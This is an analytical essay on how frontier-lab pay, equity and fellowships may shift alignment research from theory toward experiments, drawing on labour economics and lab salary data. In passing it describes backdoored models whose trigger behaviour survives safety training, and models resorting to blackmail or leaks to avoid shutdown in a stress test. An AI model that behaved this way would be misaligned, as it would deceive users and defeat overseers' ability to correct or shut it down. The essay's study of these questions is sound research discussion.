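# Frontier lab salaries and fellowships as funders of empirical alignment research

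## What the claim says and what would make it true

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes experiments on trained models and theoretical work based on argument and mathematics. A good deal of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Donors, governments and universities fund most of the rest. Some researchers say that the jobs and fellowships the labs offer pull the field towards experiments and away from theory more strongly than any foundation's grants do.

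A researcher with a mathematics degree and good programming skills might have two job offers. A frontier lab wants her to run experiments on its models, such as training a model with a hidden goal and testing whether the lab's monitoring catches it. The lab would pay her out of revenue and investors' money, partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). A nonprofit wants her to do theory, perhaps proving under what conditions a training method rewards honest answers, and would pay her from a foundation's grant. If she joins the lab, the field gets a year of experiments instead of a year of theory, and no grant database records the change.

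The claim is about what happens when many people make that choice. It compares two channels of influence on research topics. The employment channel consists of the labs' jobs, pay, equity and fellowships, and the philanthropic channel consists of grants from donors and foundations.

### Empirical and conceptual work

Empirical work is alignment research whose main evidence comes from experiments on trained models. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained language models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, then found that the hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Another example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built on a table of 323 documented events, describes as a stress test of 16 models in which models resorted to blackmail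 or leaks to avoid shutdown.

Conceptual work is alignment research, including mathematical theory, whose main evidence is argument, definition or proof. Two examples come from *AI safety technical research*, a guide by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. They propose a training scheme, describe a case in which it would fail, repair the scheme and look for the next failure, all without training a model. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu note that mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection, and they look for rules that would make such estimates trustworthy.

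80,000 Hours treats the two kinds of work as ends of a spectrum, and plenty of research falls in between. Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, began as a largely theoretical proposal, and researchers later tried a version of it on language models. Researchers who use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about how learning systems settle on solutions, likewise derive predictions about how a network changes during training and check them on small models. As a rough test, work is empirical if a failed replication would overturn its conclusion, and conceptual if only a flaw in the argument would. Some papers' conclusions could be overturned either way, and anyone who counts the field has to decide how to classify them.

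It is harder to say how much work counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a short forum post from 2026, counted only people directly trying to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It listed the Alignment Research Center (a theory nonprofit), one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. A commenter objected that many people work on aligning existing systems, that much of what they learn will probably carry over, and that "a few hundred people" do what the commenter would call direct alignment work.

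The claim makes most sense on the wider definition, which includes work on current models. The narrow definition excludes most of what the labs do, and much of what remains is conceptual. The labs' pull would then have kept the field small, and there would be little tilt towards experiments to explain.

### Who pays, and why an employer counts as a funder

Labs fund alignment research as a running cost, paying for salaries, equity and the computing power that experiments need. Philanthropic money comes mainly as grants, and its main source for most of the field's history has been Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments run grant programmes and also employ researchers directly, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023, though its count leaves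 out most of the large philanthropic commitments of 2026. The same history separates venture capital for safety start-ups from grants because investors expect a return.

Universities pay professors and doctoral students, whom surveys of the field easily miss because relevant academic work often isn't labeled as safety work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that safety work within effective altruism, the charitable movement behind much of the early funding, is small compared with even a single academic subfield. One commenter accepted the comparison but doubted that most of these subfields matter much for alignment. 80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs for people who carry out theoretical research, as opposed to leading it, are probably at universities, so universities may matter a good deal for theory.

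These categories overlap. A foundation can pay for a doctoral student, and a government can fund a nonprofit. The claim depends on who decides which questions researchers work on. A foundation decides by choosing which proposals to fund, while a lab chooses a question and then hires someone to work on it. Where the employer picks the projects, its payroll serves the same purpose as a grant programme. Payroll gives tighter control in one respect, since a manager can move a researcher to a new topic mid-year, while a foundation usually has to wait until the grant runs out.

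How far the claim holds depends on how much freedom lab researchers have. If a lab hires people and lets them follow their own interests, it funds them without steering them much. Labs also pay for some theoretical work. 80,000 Hours names two examples, Anthropic's work on conditioning predictive models and the Causal Incentives Working Group at Google DeepMind.

Still, companies have their own reasons to prefer some research questions over others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of company and university papers, concluded that business incentives increasingly shape the research priorities of leading AI companies, and that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias. This is some evidence that who pays for research affects its topic, but it is weaker evidence about theory in particular, because the study's categories do not separate empirical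 from conceptual alignment work.

A lab-run fellowship, which falls between a grant and a job, is a fixed-term paid research post that a frontier lab designs and supervises for people who are not its permanent staff. When Anthropic announced its pilot programme, it said that fellows would not be employees but would work full time for six months with its researchers, who would lead projects in selected areas such as adversarial robustness (whether a model's safeguards hold up against deliberate attack). Even if a fellow never joins the lab, the lab has paid for the work, provided the supervisor and limited the choice of topic.

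### Three meanings of "sets the balance"

People who say that labs set the balance between empirical and conceptual work could mean that labs *pay for the largest share of the research*. Showing this would require totals for every kind of payer, in money or full-time equivalents (FTE, where one FTE is one person working full time), each split between empirical and conceptual work.

The labs' share of the field depends on whether it is measured in people or money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 620 FTE were active at technical safety organisations, and its entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 85, or roughly one in seven. A commenter who works in academia thought the total was a serious undercount, because many people do safety work in organisations that don't brand themselves as safety organisations. The labs' share would be larger in money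 than in people if a lab researcher costs more, in pay and computing, than one elsewhere.

Even exact funding totals would not show how much the labs shift the balance between empirical and conceptual work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers. Sixty work at labs, and all of them run experiments. Forty work elsewhere, and half of them do theory, so conceptual work makes up 20% of the field. If all sixty lab researchers would have run experiments at universities without the lab jobs, the conceptual share would still be 20%, and the labs have not changed it. If half of the sixty would have done theory instead, the share would be 50%, and the same lab payroll has lowered it by 30 percentage points.

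A stronger version of the claim is that labs change what the next researcher chooses to work on. Evidence for this has to come from researchers' decisions. One could ask people who held both kinds of offer why they took the one they did, compare what researchers work on before and after a sharp rise in lab pay, or compare applicants who narrowly got a lab post with those who narrowly missed it. Since the claim compares labs with foundations, the same tests would have to cover grants, including how many people take up theory when a donor offers to pay for it and whether they would have done it anyway.

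Any such evidence also has to account for explanations that don't involve money. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, mainly emphasises selection effects that favour people who do easy things, though it allows that these may also be the right things to do. A commenter on *PSA* gives a more flattering explanation, that incremental work naturally looks more exciting as AI improves because the problems in today's models come to resemble the long-run problems people worried about. If either explanation is right, experiments would have gained ground even if labs had paid no better than nonprofits.

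The claim could also mean that labs *shape what newcomers learn*, before they have any job offers to compare. A useful test would compare what fellows work on during a lab-run fellowship, and some years later, with what similar applicants who trained elsewhere work on. The comparison group is essential because people who apply to run experiments at a lab probably liked experiments already.

The supply of junior posts also complicates the claim. 80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers could apply for supporting roles in empirical research right away, even without a background in machine learning, and that theory has fewer roles, especially at that level. A beginner who wants to learn on the job will therefore find more openings in experimental work, whoever is paying. Someone who picks up experimental habits at a lab may also keep them after leaving. If that person later runs a nonprofit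 team on a foundation's money, their work will appear in the records as a case of philanthropic influence.

Labs could lead in one of these senses but not the others. They might have the biggest payroll but little effect on anyone's choices, or a donor might fund a small part of the field yet change many decisions by founding the only organisation with a theory post. A donor who hopes to offset the labs by changing its grants, and so restore the balance between empirical and conceptual research, mostly needs to know about choices and training, since the payroll total shows only how large the labs' side is.

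### How the field got here

The field began small, and donors paid for most of it. In 2014 much of the work was on broad strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with little technical research. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017), a survey published by AI Impacts, put total funding in 2016 at about $6.6 million. The largest share went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. Farquhar wrote that industry teams might keep growing, but that no company had publicly committed to it. Donors did not always believe in the theory they funded. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda, and followed this with $3.75 million over three years.

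The turn towards experiments started at about this time. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) dates a partial shift to the years when OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. He traces much of it to Paul Christiano's argument that very capable AI might come from methods like the existing ones, so researchers could begin by working on those. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, now severely criticises what followed. He thinks much of what the labs called alignment research served to make their models more capable. His dating makes it hard to credit one funding channel alone, because both opened at the same time. The two also overlapped, as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

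After that the labs' part grew, though unevenly. Anthropic opened in 2021 and its first fellows started in March 2025, but OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports a decline in foundations and strategy, a family of topics that includes agent theory and forecasting, from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The early figure rests on only nine events, and the author warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched, but the decline is consistent with the other accounts. MIRI gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024.

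*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* described grantmakers as short of funds, but philanthropic funding has since jumped. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and a path to more than $1 billion in 2026 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. The funder also encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. Foundations have thus begun to bid against the labs in the labour market, where the employment channel operates.

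The claim concerns why the field moved towards experiments, which is a separate question from whether it should have. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment will take repeated rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. *PSA* takes no position on whether the shortage of work on superintelligence is good or bad, and one commenter on it defends incremental experiments but thinks the wider world underrates foundational work. Someone who thinks alignment needs experiments can still believe that lab salaries produced them and count that in the salaries' favour, while someone who wants more theory may find that donors had as much to do with its decline as the labs did.

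## What economic theory predicts about pay and research topics

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of a wage and conditions that people like or dislike, such as hours, location, colleagues and the freedom to pick one's own problems. People accept lower pay for conditions they like and require higher pay for conditions they dislike. For a researcher choosing between experiments at a lab and theory at a nonprofit, the subject of the work is one of those conditions.

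### A model of one job choice

Suppose the two jobs suit her equally well apart from pay and subject. Let w_L be the lab's annual pay, including equity, and w_N the nonprofit's. Let v be the extra money per year that would just make up for giving up conceptual work. She takes the lab post when

w_L − w_N > v

If a lab pays $300,000 a year more than a theory position, a researcher who would give up theory for an extra $200,000 goes to the lab, while one who would want an extra $400,000 stays with theory.

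Suppose 100 researchers would all do conceptual work if the pay were equal, and their values of v run evenly from $0 to $1 million a year. A pay gap of $300,000 moves 30 of them, and each extra $10,000 moves one more, so a gap of $600,000 moves 60.

This result depends on the even spread. Suppose instead that half of the group hardly mind which subject they work on, while the other half are spread evenly over the same range. A $300,000 gap then moves 65 people and a $600,000 gap moves 80, so doubling the gap adds only 15. If all 100 had a v of $700,000, neither gap would move anyone. The effect of changing the gap depends on how many people are close to indifferent at its current size, which can't be worked out from researchers' average attachment to theory.

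Some people have a negative v, because they would rather run experiments, and they would join a lab at equal pay.

The pay gap in the model is between two offers to the same person, which is harder to observe than the difference between average pay at labs and at nonprofits. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, a study of wages in universities and industry, found a gap of 28% that shrank to 13% after adjusting for self-selection and the different characteristics of the people in each sector. A raw comparison of lab and nonprofit pay could mislead in the same way. A theorist who has never trained a large model may get an offer far below a lab's average salary, or no offer.

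### What scientists give up for freedom

Measuring v directly is difficult because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so comparing different scientists hides the salary they give up for freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing several offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing a first postdoctoral post at a leading medical centre or university, 66 of whom had received 164 job offers between them. He recorded each offer's salary and whether the employer let researchers publish, rewarded them for publishing and allowed them to continue their postdoctoral projects.

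According to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015), employers who ran their research in this open, scientific way offered the same person about 20% less than other employers did. The discount also appeared when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities. When he compared offers across different people, however, these employers offered slightly more. In another test, which bears more closely on research topics, he found that offers with good research colleagues and a free choice of projects tended to rank lower in pay.

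Stern's model also shows when freedom would come with higher pay. Leaving out the subscripts, it gives the wage as

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

S is 1 if the employer takes the open approach and 0 if it doesn't. The scientist's ability is γ, and β₀ is what a unit of ability is worth to an ordinary employer. Openness adds β to that value, and the scientist captures a fraction φ of the addition in bargaining. The scientist also values openness at α per unit of ability. Pay is lower in the open job only if α is larger than φβ. If γ is 1, β is $40,000, φ is one half and α is $50,000, the open job pays $30,000 less. If β were $120,000 instead, it would pay $10,000 more. A lab that gained enough from having theorists on its staff, perhaps in reputation or recruitment, could therefore offer theory and high pay together, and its pay would then no longer draw people away from theory.

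Stern's finding that scientists trade money for control over their work probably applies to alignment, but the 20% pay discount he measured applies much less well. If a lab offers $500,000 and a theory nonprofit offers $200,000, a researcher who chooses theory gives up 60% of the lab's pay. Stern's scientists were also choosing between open and closed research, while an alignment researcher at a lab may publish freely and still have no time for theory. And as Williams points out, the biologists Stern studied may have accepted lower pay because publications would help them get better jobs later. In alignment, that motive could favour experiments if later employers value experience with frontier models more than a record of proofs.

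A market discount also differs from what each individual would accept. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would take in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much publishing they allowed. Answers varied widely. Some respondents saw publishing as a burden, and some would have given it up for free. Those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more compensation to give it up than those who valued it as a help in the job market. Abler scientists also wanted more. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later survey of over 1,900 doctoral candidates, again found some who were unwilling to give up publishing. These are stated preferences, and people may behave differently when they get a real offer.

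If attachment to theory varies as much, the alignment workforce resembles the example with a large indifferent group more than the even spread. Labs could then fill their posts cheaply with people who hardly minded leaving theory. They would have to pay the most committed theorists a great deal, or let them continue with theory.

People who go into industry may also differ from the start. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science", meaning a desire for independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. They also cared more about salary and access to resources. Some of them may have run experiments wherever they worked. But a weaker taste for science doesn't imply a preference for experiments over theory, since many experimenters also value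 independence.

Williams describes a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) that gives employers a reason to prefer late-stage research. It starts from Stern's finding and assumes that university scientists choose their own projects, while firms choose projects for their scientists and have to pay them more as a result. The model's example is a drug that takes ten stages of research and is worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. If each stage has an even chance of success (a figure added here for illustration), the project is worth about $20 million after the first stage and $5 billion after the ninth, before subtracting the cost of the remaining stages. Near the end, scientists' wages are trivial compared with the value of keeping them focused on the drug. Wages matter more at the beginning, when it makes sense to leave the work to people who accept lower pay in return for freedom.

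For alignment, this predicts that labs will pay for experiments close to their products and leave long-range theory to others, even if nobody at the labs dislikes theory. The prediction is imperfect because a lab whose leaders worry about AI safety may value research for reasons other than sales.

### Whether donors can offset the labs

A donor who wants to restore the balance needs to know how much conceptual work the rest of the field must do. Let L be the number of alignment researchers at labs and P the number everywhere else. Let a be the share of lab researchers who do conceptual work, and b the share of everyone else who does. There are then aL conceptual researchers inside labs and bP outside, so their share of the whole field is

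s = (aL + bP)/(L + P)

The donor can't set a, which is up to the labs. Rearranging gives the value of b that reaches a target s:

b = [s(L + P) − aL]/P

As an illustration, a field might have 300 lab researchers, none of whom do conceptual work, and 500 researchers elsewhere. For conceptual work to make up 10% of the field, 80 of the 800 researchers must do it, all of them outside the labs, so b must be 16%. If the labs double to 600 researchers and P stays the same, the target rises to 110 people and b must be 22%.

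So adding 300 lab researchers requires only 30 more conceptual researchers outside the labs. In general, each lab hire requires s − a more conceptual researchers elsewhere, or one for every ten hires in this case. With 500 people outside the labs, the 10% target can be met with up to 4,500 lab researchers, at which point everyone else would have to do conceptual work. If 5% of lab researchers did conceptual work, b would need to be only 13% before the labs doubled in size and 16% afterwards.

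In theory, then, donors can offset the labs. They have less room than the formula suggests, because universities and governments pay many of the researchers in P. If donors funded half of the 500 and had to find all 30 extra theorists among them, the conceptual share of their own grantees would have to rise by 12 percentage points instead of 6, which is still not extreme. The harder questions are where the 30 people would come from and how much it would cost to recruit them.

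### Finding the people and paying them

Funders could pay experimenters to switch topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Besides funding scientists' own ideas, the NIH runs competitions on narrow subjects such as childhood brain tumours, each with roughly $2–3 million set aside. Myers compared each competition's subject with scientists' earlier work and used their decisions about whether to apply to infer how much money would compensate them for moving to a less familiar subject.

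Scientists required large sums to change the direction of their research. Myers's own summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change the content of her work by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a modest change of direction would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

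Money also mattered much less than familiarity with the subject in researchers' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having earlier work in the top 1% for similarity to a competition's subject had about 100 times as much effect on applying as having work at the 80th percentile. If alignment researchers behave similarly, a call for theory proposals will mostly attract people who already work on theory or something very close to it.

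Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good but who had worse odds because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's subject. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a donor who moved 30 people into theory might have to keep paying to hold them there. But the published study found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

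The dollar figures are probably too high for alignment theory. A biomedical grant supports a laboratory with staff and equipment, while a theorist may need little beyond a salary. Researchers' reluctance to leave a familiar subject is more likely to apply to alignment, and it limits labs as well as donors. An established theorist who would find it hard to switch to experiments needs a larger pay gap before she does so. Newcomers have less to give up, so labs and donors can both influence their choice of topic for less money.

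The donor's other option is to pay theorists enough to stay. In the job-choice example with the even spread, 70 people do theory when the pay gap is $300,000. If the labs then raise their pay by another $300,000, only 40 theorists would stay. The donor could keep the other 30 by raising all 70 theorists' pay by $300,000, which would cost $21 million a year. That is $700,000 for each researcher kept, although each receives only $300,000 more. The 40 who would have stayed anyway receive $12 million of the total.

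If the donor knew each person's v, it could pay each of the 30 just enough to stay. They would need $150,000 each on average, or $4.5 million in all. But researchers have no reason to reveal how little they would accept, and paying colleagues very differently for the same work causes other problems. The labs could also raise their pay again, and the donor would then have to pay more to keep the same 40 theorists.

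Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found something similar on a national scale. Most spending on research and development goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. When the US government spends more on research, a significant part of the money therefore goes to higher wages for largely the same people. Goolsbee compared federal spending with wages in a US household survey and found the largest increases in defence-related occupations, including physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a programme that is estimated to yield 100 extra years of research would yield between 67 and 77. Postrel's *Rerouting the pork barrel* reports that most of the federal money between 1968 and 1994 went to higher salaries,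 whereas Goolsbee wrote only "a significant fraction" in his abstract.

In Goolsbee's study, government money also raised wages at firms that received none of it, and so crowded out some private research. Labs could likewise crowd out some research at alignment nonprofits, which have to pay more to keep their staff whenever the labs raise salaries. When a lab gives its existing researchers a raise, its payroll grows but it runs no more experiments, so payroll totals overstate the labs' effect on the field.

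The harm this does to alignment depends on how quickly new people can enter the field. The field is tiny compared with physics or machine learning, and it can recruit from both. Donors could probably find many more competent mathematicians without raising their wages much. People with the judgement to lead a theory programme look harder to find, and more money may not quickly increase their number.

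*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives a reason to worry about those few. Epoch AI argues that pay becomes extremely unequal when one person's work reaches a huge market and several good people can't replace one excellent one. The paper is about AI researchers in general, but the point about replacement may hold for theory too. Two capable theorists may not make up for one who sees which definition is worth working on. The offset formula counts all three equally, so a donor could reach the 10% target even if the field had lost most of its best theory. By the same argument, though, slight differences in ability can produce very large differences in pay, so the labs' highest salaries don't prove that those who remain outside are much worse.

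*Defensive Hiring* reports that when established companies spend more on research, fewer new firms tend to appear in the same industry, particularly where higher pay attracts few additional researchers. This is a correlation among commercial firms, but if something similar holds in alignment, a lab that hires someone who would have started a theory nonprofit also prevents the jobs that nonprofit would have created.

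Donors might try offering longer grants instead of larger ones, since theory can take years to produce results. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a national sample of US academics how hypothetical grants of different lengths and sizes would change their research. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks, so a young theorist with a five-year grant and no permanent job may still prefer safe problems. Longer grants and larger grants each reduced the emphasis on speed.

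### Diverting researchers and adding them

In the offset example, doubling the labs left P unchanged at 500. That assumes the 300 new lab researchers would otherwise have worked outside alignment, for instance on making models more capable or in ordinary software jobs, so the labs *added* them to the field. If the 300 had come from alignment nonprofits and universities, the labs would have *diverted* them. The results would differ a good deal, even though lab payroll would be the same in both cases.

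| Where the 300 new lab researchers come from | Total in the field | Theorists before any offset | Conceptual share | Theorists needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside alignment | 1,100 | 80 | 7.3% | 110 |
| The rest of the field, theorists and experimenters alike | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 80 |

When the labs add people, the conceptual share falls because there are more experimenters, though nobody has stopped doing theory. A donor needs to find 30 more theorists only if they care about the balance between theory and experiment rather than the amount of theory. When the labs divert people, theory loses 48 researchers. To replace them from the remaining group of only 200, the donor would need 40% of that group to be theorists.

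Lab hiring presumably both diverts researchers already in the field, such as a senior theorist at a nonprofit, and adds new ones, such as a software engineer who had never considered alignment until the lab advertised a post.

Adding researchers can still push others out if the number of positions is fixed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians in fields where Soviet work had been strong with those in fields where it had been weak. Working in the most Soviet-style field rather than the least meant about 0.13 fewer papers a year per mathematician after 1992, or 2.2 fewer in total by 2008. Unemployment among new mathematics doctorates rose sharply at the same time.

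Labs avoid some of this problem because they create jobs for the people they recruit. Donors might not avoid it if they attracted mathematicians to alignment theory without paying for more posts. The newcomers could compete with existing theorists for the same few posts, so more theorists would be looking for work while the field produced about the same amount of theory.

### Training for the jobs people expect

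The job-choice model begins when someone has two offers. By then she may have spent years preparing for one kind of work, which she may have chosen based on the jobs she expected to exist.

A student might value doing theory at $400,000 a year (her v). A theory post pays $150,000 and a lab post $450,000, so she would choose theory if she had both offers. But she has to choose her training first. If she trains in theory, she has a 50% chance of a theory post, and otherwise takes an ordinary job at $150,000. If she trains in experiments, she has a 90% chance of a lab post, and otherwise takes the same ordinary job. Including the value she puts on theory, training in theory is worth $350,000 a year to her on average and training in experiments $420,000, so she trains in experiments. Researchers who surveyed her later would find an experimenter with no theory offer, and would probably record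 that pay had not changed her mind.

A donor could change the student's decision by paying theorists more, but in this example the salary would have to rise from $150,000 to over $290,000. Or the donor could keep the salary the same and fund enough posts to raise the student's chance of getting one from 50% to about 68%. Reliable openings may be as effective as large raises at attracting newcomers, and the donor avoids paying extra to theorists who would have stayed anyway. But the donor has to convince students that the posts will still exist when they finish training.

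Moving away from an early choice of research topic can lower a researcher's pay. Diethorn and Marschke (2022) studied Americans with doctorates in biomedicine and found lasting salary penalties for people whose new jobs involved different tasks from their old ones. Postdoctoral experience raised later pay if the tasks matched but lowered it otherwise. Someone who learns to run large experiments and later moves into theory may face a similar penalty, so the training a lab encouraged could still influence researchers' choice of topic after the lab's pay advantage had shrunk.

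Preferences can also change during training. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports on a study by Roach and Sauermann, who surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 US universities at the start of their studies and again three years later. About 80% began with an interest in an academic career, and a third of those lost it entirely as they neared graduation. According to the article's full title, a lack of jobs was not the reason. So v may depend on what people do in their first years of research. A student who enjoys running experiments at a lab may come to want much less money to give up theory, while one who finds the work dull may want more.

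### Computing and access to models

Researchers also care about what they can get done. Labs have more computing power than most nonprofits and can give staff access to unreleased models, both of which make experiments more productive. Suppose a researcher could finish three good experiments a year at a lab and only one outside, and would give up $100,000 in annual pay for each extra experiment. The lab's resources are then worth as much to her as a $200,000 raise. If everyone in the even-spread example felt this way, a pay gap of $300,000 would move 50 people instead of 30. A donor who matched the lab's salaries would still lose 20 people to the lab.

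Donors can buy computing time, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the lab agrees to provide it. Theory gains less than experiments do from either, so it may be efficient for labs to run most of the experiments and outsiders to do most of the theory, regardless of pay. In that case, *a* would be at or near zero even if lab managers had nothing against theory.

An offset also has to achieve more if lab researchers are more productive. Suppose each of the 300 lab researchers produces twice as much as a researcher elsewhere. For conceptual work to make up 10% of the field's *output*, b has to be 22%, the same as if the labs had doubled their staff. But the labs' advantage per person may shrink as they grow. Epoch AI describes frontier labs as short of computing power, which limits how many experiments they can run at once. An extra researcher then has to share the available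 machines with colleagues, and some who joined for the computing power may get less of it than they hoped.

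## What labs and nonprofits pay alignment researchers

Nobody publishes the two offers that the job-choice model compares, so estimates of the pay gap rely on other records. Job adverts show the salaries that employers will state publicly. Tax filings show what US nonprofits paid their best-paid staff, company filings show total staff costs, and some websites collect self-reported pay. These records cover different people in different years, so any estimate of the gap is rough.

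### Salaries in the labs' adverts

Anthropic and OpenAI list salaries between $250,000 and $500,000 a year in six adverts for alignment researchers. Anthropic's advert is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. OpenAI's five are *Researcher, Alignment*, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

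| Post | Base salary | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | $350,000–500,000 | Machine-learning experiments on the safety of powerful models |
| OpenAI, Alignment | $295,000–500,000 | Experiments and evaluations of whether models follow human intent |
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | $295,000–445,000 | Demonstrations of how models could go wrong, and stress tests |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | $250,000–445,000 | Training and testing models for honesty and following instructions |
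| OpenAI, CoT Monitorability | $250,000–445,000 | Experiments on whether a model's reasoning gives away misbehaviour |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | $250,000–445,000 | Building and testing systems that monitor AI agents |

All six posts also come with equity, but neither lab says how much. The pay ranges are wide, and an applicant can't tell from an advert where her offer would fall. The openings also date from different points in 2026, and OpenAI had closed the Alignment Oversight post by late August. The table doesn't include Google DeepMind.

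OpenAI offered $162,000–240,000 for a research programme manager in the same alignment team. The top of that range was below the minimum it offered researchers.

Advertised salaries have changed less than one might expect. In 2024 Anthropic offered $280,000–600,000 in its advert for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. A later version gave $315,000–340,000, and by March 2026 the range was $350,000–500,000. The bottom of the range had risen by a quarter and the top had fallen. Nearly all of the growth in lab pay was in equity, which these adverts don't show.

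### How equity turns into money

A lab may grant an employee equity as *options*, which let her buy shares later at a fixed price called the exercise price. Or it may grant *restricted stock units* (RSUs), which are promises to give her shares at no charge.

The grant then has to vest, meaning the employee earns it by staying. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service and also depended on the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. OpenAI used to have the industry's standard 12-month wait before any equity vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A theorist who tries OpenAI for a few months and then returns to theory may now leave with some shares.

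The value of vested shares depends on the company's valuation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing its shares, notes that its main class of shares had no public market before the offering. Until then, employees had to rely on the company's own estimates and occasional chances to sell. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic completed an arranged sale in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

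Finally, the employee has to be allowed to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had priced them at $83 and that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell. Employees other than the founders, however, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

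A researcher might have joined Anthropic in June 2025 on a salary of $400,000, with options on 100,000 shares. The salary and the number of options are invented, but the share prices come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article on executives' pay. It gives an exercise price of $2.38 for options that Anthropic granted that month and a share value of $17.66 at the end of the year. If her options vest evenly over four years, she earns 25,000 a year, each worth the share price minus $2.38.

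| Date | Share price | Gain on all 100,000 options | Gain on one year's vesting | Salary plus one year's vesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $2.38 | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $1.53 million | $382,000 | $782,000 |
| April 2026 | $25.91 | $2.35 million | $588,000 | $988,000 |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $83.00 | $8.06 million | $2.02 million | $2.42 million |
| First trade | $111.50 | $10.91 million | $2.73 million | $3.13 million |

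The zero in the first row is a little misleading, because an option to buy at today's price has value if the price may rise. Financial Express reports that the chief executive's 992,500 options from that month counted as $4.03 million of his pay, or about $4.06 each. At that rate, her grant was worth about $406,000 when she received it, which adds roughly $100,000 a year to her salary.

The lab was therefore offering her about $500,000 a year when she chose the job. If a theory nonprofit had offered $200,000, the pay gap was $300,000, enough to move 30 of the 100 researchers in the earlier example with evenly spread preferences. Her eventual gain could have drawn her to the lab only if she foresaw it, so the fortunes of lab staff are the wrong measure of what drew them there.

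The same gain can still affect whether she stays. By November 2026 she has worked 17 months and about 35,400 of her options have vested. If she leaves for the nonprofit, she gives up the other 64,600, which are worth about $7 million at the first trading price. This makes the gap between staying and leaving nearly $3 million a year over the next few years, ten times what it was when she joined. None of the 100 researchers in the example would give up that much to work on theory.

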